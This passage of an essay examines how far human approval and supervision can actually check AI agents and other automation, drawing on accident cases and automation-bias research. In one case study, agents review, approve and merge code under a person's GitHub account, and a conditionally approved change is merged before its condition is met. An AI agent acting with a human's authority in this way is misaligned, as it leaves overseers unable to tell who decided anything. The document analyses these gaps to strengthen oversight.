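An approval on GitHub proves that an account with the necessary authority submitted it, but not that anyone read the change. This was true long before AI agents.

Farrag and Saber cite several studies of ordinary code review. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft into nine categories and found that 14% concerned defects, the fourth most common category. Code improvements were the most common, at 29%. Czerwonka and colleagues, in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), reported that about 15% of comments concerned possible defects, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. Neither study shows how many defects reviewers missed, since a low share of comments about defects could mean that the code had few. But both show that reviewers spend much of their effort on something other than catching mistakes.

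McIntosh and colleagues (2014) studied defects found after release in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. Components had more of these defects when reviewers had participated little in reviewing their changes, including when changes were approved without discussion. This is a correlation, and busy teams may both review less and write worse code. Still, it suggests that the effort behind an approval matters, and the approval itself doesn't record that effort.

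With agents, there may have been no human reviewer. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied his own firm, Bashi AI, a London start-up with an engineering team of three. He ran many Claude Code sessions through his personal GitHub account, and they reviewed, approved and merged changes under his name. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine bot updates. Every change had an approval from an account other than that of the person who wrote it. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and GitHub recorded it as his.

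A person may still have decided on some of these 71 changes. Manji made some of the decisions himself and left others to the agents, but neither he nor GitHub recorded which were which. This is one small firm that used agents very heavily, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies. But the case does show that a complete set of approvals can leave it unclear whether a person decided anything.

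The approvals from his two engineers were also hard to interpret. One had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the reviews, and then checked the agents' findings. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, this engineer answered 3 out of 5. The engineer also approved two changes "with one precondition", but GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged them before anyone had met the condition.

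GitHub's audit log, which organisations use to trace who did what, adds little. According to Farrag and Saber, its documented fields show that someone submitted a review and whether the actor was an AI agent, but not whether the review was an approval or a comment, or what the reviewer assessed. An agent that works through a person's account could presumably also appear in the log as that person.

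The log keeps these entries for 180 days, and Farrag and Saber conclude that nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed a change seven months earlier. That conclusion seems too strong, because Manji recovered the account, time, code version and approval status of each review from the pull requests, which are separate from the log. Farrag and Saber found no stated expiry date for pull requests. The harder problem is that neither the log nor the pull requests show whether anyone did the evaluation that the terms require, because evaluation is a judgement and GitHub records only the action that follows it.

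Farrag and Saber found no document, for any of the four tools at any of the nine events, that describes a record of the customer having done the required check. Claims of absence need particular caution here, because readers who had not made the study's eight formal absence claims refuted five of them, and one of the other three needed a significant qualification. Further readings supported this broader claim, but a product may keep records that its documentation does not mention. For Devin, the study had only the terms of Cognition's website. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which govern the product, make customers "responsible for all uses of the Services".

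Farrag and Saber do not claim that the missing record has harmed anyone, and they cite no dispute in which it was decisive. In a dispute, careful operators would have the most to lose, because someone who spent an hour testing a change and someone who approved it unread can leave identical approvals on GitHub. An operator who had tested the change would want to prove in a negligence claim that they took reasonable precautions, and the approval alone would not prove it.

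Operators can partly fix this themselves. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and having a person record each decision through a channel that no agent can use. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the objection that a compulsory record could easily become another box to tick. The record would be more convincing if it noted what the reviewer tested. One of Manji's engineers ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although GitHub's automated check had passed. A record of those runs would be much better evidence of checking than the word "approved".

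### Agents that buy things

These findings apply only to coding tools, which are probably among the easier agents to check. A pull request keeps a change separate from the shared code until someone merges it, and a team can usually reverse a bad merge. An agent that shops through a browser has no such review stage unless its provider or the retailer builds one, as MetaMask did for its wallet.

Retailers may leave this checking to the customer. ConductAtlas quotes the grocery service Instacart's terms, which say that people connect outside automated systems "at your own risk". The same clause warns that these tools may "act inconsistently with your intent". Whether the customer can catch such an error before paying depends largely on the agent's own controls. In the homeware shop, a useful log would have kept a copy of what the assistant saw when he tapped "yes". A stop button would have helped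 only until the order became binding.

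## Have people been blamed before for automated systems they could not control?

If the assistant's "yes" is the only trace of the lamp order, he will be easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that automated systems often put people in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility is misattributed to a person who "had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system".

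She means more by this than scapegoating, which usually requires somebody to pick a scapegoat. A moral crumple zone can result from how people set up a system, even if nobody intends it. Her best example is how US regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An "as is" clause protects a provider in a similar way.

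Elish also mentions "liability sponges", people who soak up liability. That term describes only what happens to the person, while "moral crumple zone" also covers what the arrangement protects. She writes mostly about public blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside, though she expects public blame to influence it.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. Backup pipes should have supplied more water, but somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier.

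The control-room staff faced many alarms but had no direct reading of the water level. Elish explains that they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Elish accepts that the staff made the accident much worse by switching off the pumps. But they did so because their instruments misled them, and other people had designed the control room. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running. They also had workers cut corners when testing valves to save time and money.

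Newspapers focused on the control room. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported in May, an Associated Press story began with staff who "could not tell what was happening in the reactor" and mentioned the plant's poor design only at the end.

The presidential commission on the accident was more balanced. It criticised the "mindset" at the plant and recommended more attention to how people and machines work together. But it stated that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish reads this as blaming people rather than the equipment. "Human failures" could include failures by managers and regulators, but many readers would have thought first of the people who switched off the pumps.

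### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it cannot work without that measurement.

The pilots now had to fly a plane that behaved differently from what they were used to. Under what Airbus calls "normal law", computers override any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. Without reliable speed readings, the plane switched to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. According to Elish, the two copilots at the controls had done most of their flying in Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring the systems than flying by hand.

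One of the pilots of Air France 447 pulled the nose up and kept trying to climb, although pilots learn to recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), which summarises the French investigators' findings, reports that the captain, who had been out of the cockpit, returned about 90 seconds after the trouble began. By then the plane had stalled, and it hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the first event.

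The cockpit's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither copilot could feel what the other was doing with his controls, and at one point, one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The plane also had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. When that angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

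Even so, the pilots had more power to prevent this accident than "limited control" suggests. Their controls worked, and Elish writes that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. More than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, they were still above 30,000 feet. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators found that the pilots had not applied the drill for unreliable airspeed readings. But the investigators also cited the shock of the disconnection and a lack of training in the delicate handling required at high altitude.

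### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained this combination 26 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers may automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they still leave people whatever they cannot work out how to automate. Much of that is handling emergencies. People therefore have little to do while the work is easy and have to take over when it is hardest.

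Automation also leaves people less prepared to take over. Manual skills decline without use, and people can quickly recall how a process behaves only if they use that knowledge often. They also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that people who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who has to step in suddenly must make decisions without that background.

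Watching the machine is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Managers sometimes make staff keep a log to hold their attention, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person can approve a change on GitHub without reading it.

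Bainbridge also identified a problem that extra attention would not solve. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks a person to check those decisions, which she called an impossible task. As in Matthias's example of the lifts, the person may be unable to keep up, and can then at most judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their staff get the least practice. Companies that automated to save on staff may not want to spend more on training.

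Bainbridge's short paper reviewed other people's research. She wrote that "humans working without time-pressure can be impressive problem solvers", and she recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Shutdown is impossible for an aircraft in flight but often possible for an agent choosing lamps. The shop's assistant can usually take longer than four minutes, but he still has to judge a decision he took no part in making, and he will get worse at judging lamp suppliers if he no longer deals with them.

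The person monitoring the system also cannot put most of her remedies in place. A designer or an employer has to provide simulator practice, better alarms and regular turns at manual control.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency.

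The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

- About 6 seconds before impact, Vasquez looked down.
- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. It later switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict where she was going.
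- At 1.2 seconds, it registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it gave Vasquez no alert during that second.
- About 1 second before impact, Vasquez looked up.
- At 0.2 seconds, an alert sounded as the system began a plan to slow the car gradually.
- At 0.02 seconds, she turned the wheel.

Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

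Uber had also removed several protections. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk, although it trained its drivers to expect them. It had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The Volvo's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

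About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but Uber rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. Uber knew that phone use went beyond one employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its rule against using phones, then retrained nine and dismissed nine.

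The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It said contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against "automation complacency", which is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically one that rarely fails. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

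Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Her lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat. One of them argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her only job was to watch the road.

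### Did the inquiries blame only the people at the controls?

None of the three main inquiries did. FlightGlobal pointed out that the French investigators gave "causes", in the plural, for Air France 447, and AeroSafety World (2012) counted 41 recommendations, including ones on pilot training and equipment certification. The BEA, the French air safety authority, states on the opening page of its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that its investigations are not intended to apportion blame or liability. The NTSB has the same policy, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

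Elish's argument is therefore a better criticism of newspapers and prosecutors than of accident investigators. CNN's story on the French findings led with the pilots and didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane. In Tempe, the investigators found failings by a driver, a company and a state agency, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

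An inquiry can still affect who gets blamed by how it ranks causes. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors, but also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have expected it from some of its drivers, and the NTSB could reasonably have ranked the company's failure to plan for inattentive drivers first.

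Vasquez did neglect a real duty, however, and it is hard to argue that she could not control the car. She could have taken over at any moment by braking or steering, and she had taken over about 19 minutes before the crash, three seconds after an alert. But the blame she received was incomplete, because Uber had months to restore any one of several protections, while she had a few seconds to act. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that send an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds, and solved the radar problem so that the Volvo's braking could stay on.

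The staff at Three Mile Island fit the definition of a moral crumple zone best, because they could not observe what they needed to know. The Air France pilots fall somewhere between them and Vasquez. They had the means and time to recover, but their training and cockpit left them badly prepared.

### Where blame lands and where it belongs

Elish shows who tends to be blamed, but gives no rule for deciding who should be. Calling blame "misattributed" assumes that someone else deserved it, which requires a separate theory, such as Matthias's principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the person at the controls and leaves out the people who designed the system.

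Even if all of this is true, one could still argue that operators should stay responsible because one person must have the last word. US aviation rules apply this principle by making the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and... the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Flying has become much safer under this rule, though Elish credits automation for the improvement. Giving one person final authority also doesn't require excusing everyone else from blame.

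The aviation safety expert Jerome Lederer made a more practical proposal in 1974, which Elish quotes. He wanted investigators to replace the label "pilot error" with categories that explain the error, such as error caused by the aircraft's design, by ignorance or by a deliberate breach of good practice. Those categories would separate the misleading instruments at Three Mile Island from the phone in Tempe, two cases that the term "moral crumple zone" tends to group together.

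Elish also gives a case in which people blamed the machine. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display showed an error, as if it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the *New York Times* ran a headline blaming a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests several reasons for the difference. The accidents came to light slowly, after months of investigation, and the technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended.

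People who use AI agents may lack that last protection. Everyone could agree that the Therac-25 had given the wrong dose. But if an agent buys cheap lamps from an unknown maker after its owner asked for low prices, the provider can argue that the agent worked as designed and that the assistant should have refused the order. Elish's comparison suggests that people will blame supervisors most readily when an agent does something foolish without obviously breaking down.

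Elish's cases are a less exact precedent for disclaimers, though, because the people blamed were supervisors, while disclaimers are aimed at operators. Air France, Uber and the plant's owners ran the machines, so they are the equivalent of an AI agent's operator. (Uber had also developed the driving system, which put it in the provider's position too.) A large operator has powers that Vasquez lacked. It can add a second person, review the video or refuse to use a system that gives too little warning. Elish's argument is a good reason not to let a company pass all the blame down to its assistant, but a much weaker reason to excuse the company itself. The comparison with Vasquez or the pilots is closer for someone who is both operator and supervisor.

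### Bystanders and uncounted corrections

Elish extends the idea to people who never agreed to supervise anything. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its self-driving cars that attributed all but one of the accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions. She suggests that Google's cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected, and that those drivers took all the blame for collisions the cars' caution had helped cause.

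Uber's records have a similar pattern. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents before Herzberg's death while the automated system was driving. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. This is consistent with Elish's suggestion but does not confirm it, because rear-end collisions are common in city traffic and the NTSB did not compare the test cars with ordinary cars on the same roads.

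Elish and Tim Hwang called their earlier paper on the history of autopilot litigation *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, and Elish cites historians who find that people tend to overestimate machines and underestimate humans. One reason may be that the corrections people make are hard to see. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The plants would have looked more self-sufficient than they were.

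Uber's test drivers took over when the system could not cope and recorded its unusual behaviour on a tablet, and the company used test-drive data to improve the software. In one of the 37 incidents, a driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, and hit a parked car. The NTSB lists this as one of two incidents in which the test car was the striking vehicle, though there would have been no crash to list if the driver had also avoided the parked car.

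The same thing could easily happen in the homeware shop. If the assistant rejects forty of the agent's bad orders and approves one, the owner will see a well-stocked shop and the one mistake he approved. Counting the orders he rejected would give her a fairer view of his work and a better idea of how often the agent gets things wrong.

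## Does holding people responsible make them better at supervising machines?

The main practical defence of disclaimers is that people have a reason to look for an agent's mistakes if they know they will be held responsible for them. Even if the shop's assistant doesn't deserve all the blame for the lamps, the prospect of blame could make him read the next approval prompt more carefully.

Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, first with flight simulators and more recently with AI advice. Most of them study automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

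In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulation. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons as their plane passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of those six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

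They underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still did better overall than students without it, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so taking the aid away would have been a poor remedy.

### Accountable students and accountable pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and automation bias* that students made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for something narrower, such as reacting quickly or tracking the target, did not reduce these errors.

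This supports the defence of disclaimers only if people expect to be asked how carefully they supervised, because people improve at whatever they expect to be asked about. If the shop owner judges her assistant by how quickly he clears the approval prompts, he is accountable for his work but has no extra reason to read the prompts.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) ran a related study with professional pilots of highly computerised aircraft. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. When the simulator gave a false engine fire warning that other instruments contradicted, every pilot who received it shut the engine down.

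But some pilots said they felt accountable for how they used the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them. These pilots were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues found this only when they went back over the results of a small sample, and the cause could run the other way, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professional pilots also work under strict rules about responsibility, so the experimenters' instructions may have added little. Either way, the result gives little reason to expect disclaimers to improve supervision, since they impose responsibility from outside, in a document the supervisor may never have read.

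Research outside automation suggests why the effects of accountability vary so much. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), a review of that research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they must explain how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose preferences they don't know. People who find out only afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend it. Disclaimers meet few of these conditions, because they concern the outcome rather than the process and many customers will first read them after something has gone wrong.

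### Why people stop watching reliable machines

An automated system that works well gives its supervisor less reason to watch it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, which reports two experiments with 40 people. Each person did four half-hour sessions on a flight simulator, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for malfunctions. The participants had to catch any malfunctions the system missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

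After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose system's reliability kept changing. It made little difference whether the constant level was high or low. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught nearly every failure, regardless of the system's reliability.

Complacency in this experiment therefore depended largely on where busy people put their attention. Someone with three tasks will reasonably neglect the one that seems to be running well. The shop's assistant is in this position when he taps "yes" between customers. The owner could reduce the problem by giving him an hour with no other work, but she probably bought the agent to avoid paying for that hour.

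Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency in both experts and novices, mostly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

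Their conclusion about training is a little too bleak. In *Automation bias and errors*, another study from 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that students taught about automation bias made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors. It may be easier to teach someone to check an instruction in front of them than to notice that one is missing. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. Uber put a second employee back in its test cars after the crash in Tempe, but these results suggest that companies should not expect too much from that measure alone.

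*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers a more hopeful argument. Many experiments that find automation bias use online workers, who want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the studies in this survey found much weaker automation bias or none. The survey suggests that the other participants may have had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. If so, real operators should do better than online workers, and making them responsible might help. But experts also know more than online workers, and these studies cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of incentive. Even people with plenty of both can make mistakes, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did.

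### Paying people to check AI

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 isolate the effect of incentives by paying only some participants for accuracy. Payment is only a rough substitute for legal responsibility, but it makes mistakes costly.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six obscure questions about films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would rarely be sensible. In one experiment with 843 participants, some could consult the AI and others could not. About half of each group gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. Saying "I don't know" cost nothing.

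| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and gave more correct answers. But they were still much less accurate than people without AI, and much less willing to say they didn't know. In another experiment, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically, as an agent's proposal does in an approval prompt. Having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, still about half the rate without AI.

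Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. In the first, access to AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15 when the AI was wrong. In the third, some participants received immediate feedback and a reward for each correct answer. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they were far more likely to override bad advice. Wrong advice still made them less accurate, though, and because the experiment combined the reward with feedback, the reward may not explain all of the improvement. Operators often lack immediate feedback; the lamp burned someone a month after the assistant approved the order.

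Two other studies found that incentives did little. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Anyone who completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right earned a bonus equal to their full hourly rate, which is large for this kind of work. On the sentences that a fact-checking AI found hardest, people working alone scored 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

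The bonus made people slower, so they were probably trying harder. On sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, it also raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%, although this result only just reached statistical significance. But when people could see the AI's reasoning and verdict, the bonus did not stop them from repeating its mistakes.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Performance bonuses had no consistent effect, but people accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. The same could happen in the shop if the assistant had to find another supplier every time he rejected one. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance best, and sceptics caught more errors than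 enthusiasts. The people keenest to adopt an agent may therefore be the worst at checking it.

An incentive can also reward the wrong thing. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept the AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3p per correct answer, plus 6p for working out photographs on which the AI's confidence was low.

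The first group accepted the AI's answer about 50% of the time, the second 13% and the third 20%. Yet overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3%. Many people in the second group chose to "work it out" and then entered the answer the AI had already shown them, and some admitted doing this for the bonus. But the targeted bonus raised accuracy from about 50% to 57% where people tended to be better than the AI.

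A contractual duty to review resembles the second group's bonus because both reward evidence of checking, whether or not the checking was useful. An operator who wants protection in a dispute may care most about having a record that somebody clicked "approve".

These studies disagree on whether incentives work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and accountability, which fits the results but does not explain them. One possible explanation is that incentives help most when people can already notice an error. Someone who remembers the turtle can easily ignore the AI, but someone checking an unfamiliar claim has to find out the truth first, and a bonus does not help them know where to look. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

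The sums were also small, and none of these participants faced a lawsuit. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more deferential to the machine. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, argues that doctors may find it legally safer to follow a machine's recommendation than to depart from it. A disclaimer gives an operator less of this protection, since the operator is responsible even if it did what the agent suggested. The assistant still has a reason to defer, because he can tell the owner that the agent recommended a bad order, but he has no such excuse for an empty shelf if he rejects a good one.

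### Green's objection to human oversight policies

Governments have often relied on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials must be free to override the machine, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

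Green has two objections to these policies. First, he argues that research on how people use algorithms suggests people cannot oversee them as the policies expect. Overseers follow bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. His second objection is that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a dubious algorithm and answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If the decision is bad, blame falls on that official rather than on the people who built and bought the system.

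The second objection applies quite closely to disclaimers. A provider can release an agent that it knows to be unreliable in some respects because operators have promised to check the agent's work. The promise makes the product look safer on paper even if few operators can keep it. However, operators choose to use an agent, while people assessed by a government algorithm usually have no choice. This makes the arrangement fairer to operators, but not to the guest with the burned hand.

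Human checking can improve on an AI's judgements, so Green's first objection is too sweeping if it means that checking is useless. In the Google DeepMind study, the AI alone judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. Jain and colleagues had people rate all the sentences, took a majority vote, and used the human verdicts only for the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. On those, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and the combination raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose because the researchers used human judgement only where the AI was unsure. However, they chose the exact cut-off after collecting the ratings, so the result may overstate the gain.

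Green recommends something close to testing where human judgement helps. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt it, and to let the public review the case. Providers of AI agents could be asked for similar evidence before relying on customers to check the agents' actions. A provider might have to show, for example, that ordinary users who see its approval prompt reject most bad orders.

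### What a bigger penalty can change

Holstein and colleagues offer a simple model that helps show what responsibility can and cannot improve. A person must either accept a machine's answer or work out their own. The machine is right with probability *P*(AI), and the person with probability *P*(H). A correct answer brings a reward *r*, a wrong one brings a penalty *p*, and working out an answer takes effort worth *e*.

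Accepting the machine's answer is then worth *P*(AI) × *r* − (1 − *P*(AI)) × *p*. Working it out is worth the same expression with *P*(H) in place of *P*(AI), minus *e*. A rational person therefore accepts the machine's answer whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *e* / (*r* + *p*)

The last term means that it can be rational to accept the answer of a machine that is less accurate than oneself, because checking takes effort. Suppose the assistant would judge 80% of orders correctly if he looked into them, and the agent gets 75% right. If looking into an order takes effort worth £2 to him, and the reward and penalty add up to £20, the last term is 0.1. He will then accept the answers of any agent that is right at least 70% of the time, including this one. If a larger penalty brings the total to £100, the last term falls to 0.02, the threshold rises to 78%, and he starts checking. This is the strongest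 defence of disclaimers, and there is some evidence for it in the students who made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy.

Suppose the prompt shows only a price and a quantity, so that the assistant would be right just 60% of the time. The agent is right more often than he is, so he should accept its answer however large the penalty. The penalty makes him care more about the result but gives him no way to improve it. Bainbridge's objection to asking people to check decisions that a computer makes better applies here too.

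In practice he might be able to raise his accuracy, for instance by looking up the maker, and a heavier penalty would give him a reason to do so. But this works only if he can get the information. In the Google DeepMind study, showing people the search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy on the hard sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. With the bonus alone, accuracy was 68.9%. The advantage of showing evidence disappeared in later rounds, when the raters had more practice. Being responsible gives an operator a reason to look for a product that displays its evidence, and he can choose one if it is for sale, but a supervisor usually has to use whatever appears on the screen.

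The model also leaves out operators' option to refuse. In the film experiment, money made people somewhat more willing to say "I don't know". A shop owner who expects to pay for bad orders might similarly decide not to let an agent buy electrical goods. That could prevent more harm than reading prompts more closely, and it doesn't require her to spot a particular mistake.

A lack of time is harder to overcome. People whom Holstein and colleagues paid a bonus to concentrate on difficult photographs finished 23.6 of them on average, compared with 25.4 in the group without a bonus. The Google DeepMind bonus also slowed people down. If the assistant needs three minutes to check an order and the agent prepares 200 a day, checking them all would take ten hours. Threatening him with the cost of a mistake might persuade him to spend three minutes on some orders, but the owner would still have to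 cut the number of orders or pay someone else to check the rest.

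## How much of an AI agent's work can one person follow and stop?

The shop's assistant would need ten hours to check the 200 orders that one fairly slow agent handles in a day. A coding agent can take several actions a minute, and some people run more than one at once.

Suppose a supervisor watches *k* agents, each of them takes *r* actions a minute, and checking one action takes *t* minutes. Together the agents take *k* × *r* actions a minute, while the supervisor can check 1/*t*. The share of actions that the supervisor can check is therefore at most

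1 / (*k* × *r* × *t*)

If four agents each take six actions a minute and a supervisor needs half a minute to check one action, the supervisor can check two of every 24 actions, or one in twelve. The table gives other cases, with rates invented for illustration.

| Agents | Actions a minute, each | Time per check | Largest share one person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 30 seconds | All |
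| 1 | 6 | 30 seconds | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 30 seconds | 1 in 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 seconds | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 30 seconds | 1 in 60 |

The formula assumes that the agents keep working while the supervisor reads. Approval prompts make them wait, so no action takes effect unchecked. But if the supervisor spends half a minute checking each action, four agents can work at only a twelfth of their normal speed. The supervisor can restore that speed by spending 2.5 seconds on each prompt, which leaves little time to read before approving.

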